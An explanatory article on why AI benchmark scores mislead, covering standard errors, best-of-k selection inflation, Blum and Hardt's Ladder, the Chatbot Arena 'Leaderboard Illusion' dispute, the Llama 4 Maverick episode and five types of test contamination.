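# Benchmark overfitting and conflicting evaluation results for AI models

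## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most of these models today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and then answer questions or write code. Benchmark scores can rise even when models haven't improved, and a developer's score for a model often differs from the one an outsider obtains. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights.

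Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability it is meant to measure), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns answers into a number. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is a set of grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's final answer equals the stored answer.

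GPQA Diamond, a science test, is simple enough to show most of what can go wrong with a benchmark score. Its parent set, GPQA, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, after more than half an hour on average with open access to the web. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. The 65% and 34% scores are for the full set, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives them for the 198. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

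### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

An internal evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model, and an external evaluation is one run by anyone else. Developers publish internal results when they release a model. Benchmark authors often keep public leaderboards. Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and takes results for others from those leaderboards, partly because some tests cost too much to repeat.

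Governments also test models, but testing before release depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might keep new models from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced systems. In the United States, the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later, the White House had still not published it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

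Benchmark results have influenced AI funding and research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US military speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of funding. In 2012, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom.

Evaluation results now also inform safety decisions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report released with the model, Anthropic explained that it had withheld the model from general release because of a large increase in capabilities, and had given it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty,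 that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic based the public version's safeguards on these two judgments.

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks" (Article 51). Under Recital 111, these benchmarks should be strong predictors of capability and risk. One proposal in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* is to combine scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks into a compact measure of capability and use it to identify high-impact models. How well existing benchmarks meet the recital's standard is an open question.

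### The set-up behind the number

A score such as "90% on GPQA Diamond" depends on the test set-up, the sample of questions and the model's training, so it is not a property of the model alone, as its size is.

A benchmark score can depend on the format of a model's answers. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, ten points worse than guessing. The scoring program gave credit only to answers in a set format, which the model often failed to follow. The 15% is therefore a poor measure of how much chemistry the model knew.

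For models that work as agents, the scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory, has a larger influence. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The sample of tasks can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

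A score also depends on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and submit the most common one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that when OpenAI tested its models on AIME, a mathematics competition, it took the majority vote over 64 attempts for o1 and over 8 for o3. Both results are labeled "AIME" despite this difference.

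The hardest factor in a benchmark score to observe is how much the model trained on material resembling the test. Evaluators rarely know this because language models train on vast, loosely filtered crawls of the web. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, compares such training to exam preparation, where a weaker student who crammed can beat a stronger one who did not.

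Two honest evaluators can get very different scores for the same model if their evaluation settings differ. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, across 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

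### Contamination, adaptive overfitting and construct validity

A score can mislead even when the set-up is identical. People tend to call every such case "overfitting" or "gaming", but the cases differ in ways that determine what evidence would reveal the problem.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability being tested. Suppose a student posts a GPQA chemistry question and its solution on a forum, and a web crawl adds the page to a model's training data. The model later picks the right option because it saw the answer in training, and it may be no better at chemistry than before. To guard against this, Epoch AI blocks automated crawlers from its published test transcripts, and Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its composite index on tests whose questions or answers are not public.

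Adaptive overfitting is score inflation caused by repeatedly choosing models or settings based on their results on the same test. It can happen even when no answers have leaked. For example, a developer might have twenty versions of a model, each of which would correctly answer 80% of an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 198 such questions, their scores will vary around 80% by chance. If the developer keeps the top scorer, the published score may be 83% or 84%, but that version would still average about 80% on new questions.

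Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. AIME bars calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Even with no leaked answers and no prior selection, a model could score high on this year's AIME and still make arithmetic errors in an engineering calculation. The score would be accurate, but it would not show that the model is good at mathematics in general.

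Testing a model on new questions written by the same procedure separates these cases fairly well. The score falls if a leak or repeated selection had inflated it, but a validity problem remains unchanged. Telling a leak from repeated selection requires looking at the history of evaluations, because a model can be contaminated on its first and only run, whereas adaptive overfitting takes many evaluations on the same test.

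Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to capture. Developers can do this by training heavily on problems that resemble the test. This practice is better treated as a loss of construct validity, because the score has come to measure preparation for one style of question. It is not contamination in the strict sense, since no answers leak, and new questions of the same type would not reveal it.

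Validity is harder to check than leakage because nobody can measure an ability directly and compare it with the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two indirect checks. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on, for example, a geography quiz (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's finding that scores correlate highly even across nominally different fields casts some doubt on the second condition. Epoch AI suggests that models may have something like general intelligence, or that companies may work on every field at once before each release. Under either explanation, a high mathematics score is weaker evidence of specifically mathematical ability than it appears to be. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks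 and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

### The standard error of one score

A score also moves by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. What one wants to know is the share of the whole pool that the model would get right, and the score is an estimate of it. If a model answers n independent questions and gets a proportion p of them right, the standard error of the score is

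SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model gets 90% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 4 points, from roughly 86% to 94%. Across many new sets of 198 questions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true share of questions the model answers correctly.

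The interval is widest at a score of 50%, where it extends 7 points either side. Halving its width takes four times as many questions. Measuring a 90% score to within one point either side would take about 3,460 questions.

Running the same test again reduces only some of the uncertainty in a score. Miller splits a score's variance into a part that comes from which questions the test contains and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Repeated runs shrink only the second part. Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on this test, measured GPT-5 at 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. The formula for a single run would give 2.6 points. Counting 16 runs of 198 questions as 3,168 separate questions would give about 0.6 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

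The simple formula for the standard error also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several marks at once. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

The standard error does not detect bias in a score. If leaked answers raised a model's score from 80% to 95%, the formula would give a narrow interval around 95%. GPQA Diamond's questions were also filtered for difficulty rather than drawn at random, so the imagined pool contains only questions that would pass the same filter. Still, the standard error gives a minimum for the uncertainty in a score, and researchers usually omit it. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

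### Levels and rankings

Benchmark scores are used to estimate how many similar questions a model would answer correctly and to rank models against each other. A benchmark can get one of these right and the other wrong. If every model's score is five points too high, the ranking is still correct, but every score is wrong. A buyer choosing between two models can still use those scores, but a developer or regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

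Across older image benchmarks, models kept largely the same ranking, but their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt reports that popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same order again. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

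Hardt is less confident about language models. The image models in those comparisons were trained on the same data, but language models have had different and unknown amounts of preparation for the test, so a worse model can outrank a better one. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into a single ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

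Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models from eight developers with its own measurements. Both sets of scores rank the models in the same order. The scores differ by at most 2.8 points, and no single difference is statistically significant, though six of the seven scores published by the developers themselves were higher than Epoch AI's. This agreement is good evidence that those developers reported their results fairly, but much weaker evidence of how well the models understand science, because both sides used the same 198 questions and leaked answers would have raised both sets of scores.

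GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the highest-scoring models. On September 1, 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, an independent evaluator, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. First and third place differ by only one and a half questions, while the standard error of each score is about three questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

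## How repeated selection on one test inflates scores

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a developer tests several versions of a model on the same benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score. That score was probably helped by luck, so it can be inflated even if no answers leaked. The amount of inflation depends on the number of versions tested and the size of the test.

### The best of k scores

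Suppose a developer has k versions of a model, all with the same true score μ. Each version's test result is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The chance that one result falls below μ + xs is Φ(x), the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution at x. The chance that all k results fall below that value is therefore Φ(x)ᵏ.

For k = 27, Φ(x)ᵏ reaches one half at x ≈ 1.95, so the best of 27 results has an even chance of exceeding the true score by at least 1.95s. The average excess is slightly larger, almost exactly 2s, because luck occasionally pushes the best result much higher. For any k, the average excess is at most s√(2 ln k), which grows very slowly with k. The table gives the average excess for versions that would each get 80% right.

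| Versions tested (k) | Average excess of the best score | On 198 questions (s = 2.8 points) | On 10,000 questions (s = 0.4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 4.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 5.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51s | 7.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |

The size of the test affects score inflation more than the number of versions does. Going from 27 versions to 1,000 adds less than four points of inflation on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and half a point on a test with 10,000 questions.

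Real versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the inflation is smaller than in the table. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is multiplied by √0.5. For twenty versions on 198 questions, it falls from 5.3 points to 3.8.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation τ, luck accounts for s²/(s² + τ²) of the winner's lead on average. Choosing the top scorer is then a sensible way to find a good version, but its score still overestimates its quality on average.

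Developers who tune prompts rather than models face the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers searches over instructions, worked examples and larger programs built around a fixed model. It proposes a correction named SIREN, which repeatedly splits the benchmark, selects a prompt on one part of each split and scores it on the other. The average of these scores estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the search.

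### Fixed and adaptive choices

The calculation above assumes that the developer fixed all k versions before seeing any results. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality implies that on a test of n questions, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 questions, a thousand scores will all be within 2.3 points of their true values with at least 95% probability. For a million scores, the margin is 3.0 points.

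This guarantee fails when each new version depends on earlier scores, which is how people normally develop models. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Competitors submit a list of predicted labels and see how many are right. The attacker submits random lists of zeros and ones, keeps those that score at least 50%, and chooses each label in the final submission by a majority vote of the kept lists.

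Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels, compared with √(log k / n) for the best single list. With 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions, the best single list would score about 52%, while the majority vote would score about 57%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack raised the score on the 4,000 labels the leaderboard used but did no better than a coin flip on the other 8,000.

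This kind of overfitting can happen without an attacker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ordinary analyst working with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept aside for checking), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy on these data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

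### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy relies on the fact that a leaderboard only needs to show the best score so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reveals nothing about submissions that fail to improve on it clearly. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden labels.
2. Compare the result with the best score published so far.
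3. If the new score is better by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the best published score is 80%, a submitter who gets 80.6% sees only 80% again, while one who gets 81.4% sees 81%. The attacker who submits random lists learns almost nothing, because after a few lucky lists, hardly any others beat the published score by enough to change it.

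The proof works by counting how much the leaderboard can reveal. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so a list of the rounds in which the score changed, with the new values, records all the feedback in about (1/η + 2)·log(4k/η) bits. B bits of feedback can lead a competitor to at most 2ᴮ different models, and Hoeffding's inequality can bound the sampling error for all of them at once.

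A smaller step reveals more, while a larger one makes the published score coarser. With the best step size, the worst-case error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because the error depends only on the logarithm of the number of submissions, it grows slowly as submissions increase. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √(log k / n). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap between these bounds with a randomized version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4.

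Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own step size, using the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition. It changed only a few positions in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The Ladder's protection weakens when a competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, because each account receives its own feedback.

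### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a different safeguard for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many ideas against one holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. It has a threshold T, a level of random noise and a budget B, and handles each proposed model in these steps:

1. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
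2. If the two differ by less than T, give or take some noise, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose model has not overfitted learns only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that swapping any one holdout example for another would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about particular examples to exploit them.

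The required size of the holdout set grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but also with roughly the square root of B, the number of queries allowed to reveal overfitting. The number of questions an analyst can ask therefore grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set, although Dwork and colleagues ran it with less noise than their proof requires.

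Thresholdout is hard to apply to today's language model benchmarks, which often have no training set resembling the test. Training and test scores would then differ by more than the threshold on most queries, which would soon use up the budget.

### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had reused the main image benchmarks for almost a decade with neither safeguard, so severe overfitting was theoretically possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for it by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo site and period and had the same kind of online workers check the labels.

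Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance could not explain this, because the new ImageNet test, with 10,000 images, had a margin of error of only about one point. Recht and colleagues considered two other causes. The models might have overfitted to the old images (the adaptivity gap), or the new images might be harder despite the careful copying (the distribution gap).

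To check whether overfitting explained the lower scores on the new tests, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had presumably been tuned more on the old tests, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of models barely changed. The researchers also recovered almost the original accuracies by choosing the easiest of their candidate images.

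This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it depends on the assumption that newer models had more opportunity to overfit. Inflation that affected every model equally would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Kaggle offers a cleaner test, because it splits each competition's test set into a public part, which gives feedback during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. When the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance.

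In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. The top tenth of submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, but in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, this group's public and private scores differed by about one point at most.

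Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, and the others had very small test sets or data from only a few people. For example, one had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another drew all its brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They could not rule out mild overfitting, because the two scores differed by more than chance would predict in three of the four largest competitions, although the differences were small in absolute terms.

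### Why reuse did so little harm, and whether language models are different

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay that sets out the argument of his book, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and reused them constantly. Hardt thinks this should not have worked. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine summarized his view of today's benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable.

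One explanation for their success is that researchers behave somewhat like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt pointed out that a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old best learns little about the test set. Another explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, so a thousand models provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also cites work showing that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit, because a wrong guess reveals less about the right answer.

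Another explanation is that a successful model can be described briefly. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes this idea to Arora and Zhang, who imagined explaining a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing learned from the test. If a short explanation is enough, the model can't contain much information about particular test questions. For a 100-bit description, the counting argument used for the Ladder limits the error to about 6 points on 10,000 questions. On 198 questions, the limit is about 43 points, which is too large to be useful.

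These explanations apply only partly to language models. Versions of one model still make similar mistakes, which limits inflation. But many benchmarks have far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues recommended, and GPQA's four answer options give less protection against inflation than ImageNet's thousand classes.

Language model leaderboards also tend to report several tasks at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) argues that this weakens the Ladder explanation. Even a leaderboard that reveals only new best results can leak a lot of information, because a model can be the best under many different weightings of the tasks. Using only this feedback, the paper's deliberate attacks on four language model benchmarks inflated the best score and sometimes made the wrong model win. The paper leaves open whether ordinary development would cause the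 same harm.

Unequal preparation for the test, which Hardt describes, can also change a language model ranking, even if no one has overfitted to the test's results. His remedy is to give all models similar preparation by fine-tuning them on the same task-specific data before the test. Because preparation can differ, the older evidence that rankings hold up when a test is reused gives only limited reassurance about a language model leaderboard. It gives even less if some developers can make more attempts than others, as critics alleged about the most popular leaderboard.

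### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ and estimates the probability that i beats j as πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

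In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. The team found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. By sampling comparisons from January to March 2025, the team identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks were included.

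This is the best-of-k effect. Singh and colleagues tested it by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from picking the best variant. Their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, but the detailed account gives about 50 points for 20, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the real effect. The margins of error on the two identical copies are a better guide, and they imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, picking the best of two equally good variants would raise the score by 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

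#### Unequal access to data

The second complaint was that some companies received far more Arena data than others. A company that serves its model through its own interface can collect every prompt the Arena sends it, while providers whose models run on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On a single day, one model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka.

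Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the benefit of training on such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

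The share of wins rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Training on Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style prompts but no better at general knowledge questions. This is a problem of construct validity rather than luck, so the gain would persist on new prompts of the same kind.

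Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking when the prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models where the prompts shifted from one task to another, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the other three.

### LMArena's reply

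LMArena, the organization behind the leaderboard, disputed several of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It mainly objected to the claimed gain from private testing, because the simulation drew scores from a distribution whose spread Singh and colleagues had chosen. The result therefore reflected that choice and not the Arena's data. This criticism is fair. LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

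That estimate corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would add about 10 points. The number of votes could therefore account for most of the difference between this gain and the 22 points implied by Cohere's experiment. Either gain adds little to the share of votes a model wins, but it can move the model several places where scores are close together.

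LMArena added that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive after release. Selection does not bias the new votes, but if the score pools old and new votes, the inflation falls only as the old ones become a smaller share. A model with 3,000 votes from before the selection and 3,000 from after it would keep about half the inflation. The Arena had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the inflation would have been greatest at launch.

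LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, and it is also why selection inflates scores. When two models are equally good, a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from random variation. LMArena also argued that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best models. Private testing can do this and still inflate scores, because the winner's lead can be partly real and partly luck.

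LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all part of their own study, and no variants from academic groups. A policy open to everyone can still favor large companies if smaller groups don't know about it or have few variants to test.

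LMArena responded to the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard by giving a figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different things. Singh and colleagues separated fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, from models that only have downloadable weights, with 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also explained that sampling was unequal because it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

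LMArena also rejected the training experiment as evidence about the Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training that raises a model's ArenaHard score will raise its Arena score by the same amount. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help a model do well on Arena-like prompts, but not how much the model would gain with human voters.

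Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every private result and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena planned more limited changes. It would state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants, and it would mark which models it had retired. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

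Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Singh and colleagues also noted that nothing guaranteed that the public could use the same version of a model that appeared on the leaderboard. Shortly before their paper, in April 2025, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model that people could download.

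LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and updated its policies. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. Meta denied training on test sets. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

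More votes would correct the score of a variant that ranked high by luck, but in Maverick's case they would only have made the experimental version's score more precise.

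## How answers reach a model in training and during a test

Unlike repeated selection, contamination requires a leak, either during training or during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types, according to what reaches the model and which remedy would have prevented it.

### The five types

Suppose a benchmark describes patients with rare diseases and asks which gene is responsible. Its authors intend it to test reasoning from clinical evidence.

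Direct contamination occurs when the benchmark's own questions and answers are in the training data, including reworded or translated copies. Benchmark authors can prevent it by keeping the test private. Developers can prevent it by removing every copy from their data, but this is hard even for careful developers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried to filter out test questions. The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

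Derivative contamination occurs when the training data contain the sources that the question writers used. If they based the gene questions on published case reports, a model may recall a report instead of reasoning about the patient. Keeping the questions private doesn't help, because the reports are already public. The writers can instead check whether their sources are public, or write questions that require combining several sources. Whether such recall is contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Reading case reports is a legitimate way to prepare for a test of medical knowledge.

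Temporal contamination occurs when a model trains on data from after the answer became known. A question might ask a model to predict which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the gene's discovery. A model trained on later data can recall the answer. Checking the question's sources won't reveal this problem, because they predate the discovery. Test designers can avoid it by asking only about matters that were still unresolved when the model's training data ended.

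Distributional contamination occurs when a question is new but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues cite arithmetic word problems that models answer well until someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause. Writing questions after the training cutoff doesn't help if the questions follow an old template. Evaluators can check for this by altering questions in ways that should not matter and reporting how far the score falls. Since no particular answer leaks, this type overlaps with poor construct validity. Angulo and colleagues accept the overlap and count a case as contamination when the training data caused the problem.

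Acquired contamination occurs when the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Changes to the training data can't prevent this, because the model finds the answer after training. Evaluators have to isolate the model, remove answers from the test environment and read the transcripts afterwards.

### How much exposure raises scores

Leaked test questions do not always change a model's score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels between 1% and 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models were much more accurate on leaked questions from ARC and HellaSwag, but the leaks made little difference on MMLU. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because leaked questions may also be easier or better known than the rest. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which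 answers a model sees.

In an early experiment, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions, then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded versions for 16 passes (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*). Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on MMLU questions translated into Chinese still raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. Training on reworded questions also raised a related coding model's score from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

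These gains are close to a worst case, since the models were trained on little except the test. But Yang and colleagues also found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in a public training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. A developer who uses text generated by another model can therefore train on test questions without copying the test.

#### Copies, model size and later training

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch to measure how the effect depends on the amount of exposure. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The researchers added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to otherwise clean web text.

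With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies would make up a very large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. The threshold of 100 copies is therefore weak evidence of where the jump would occur in a commercial model.

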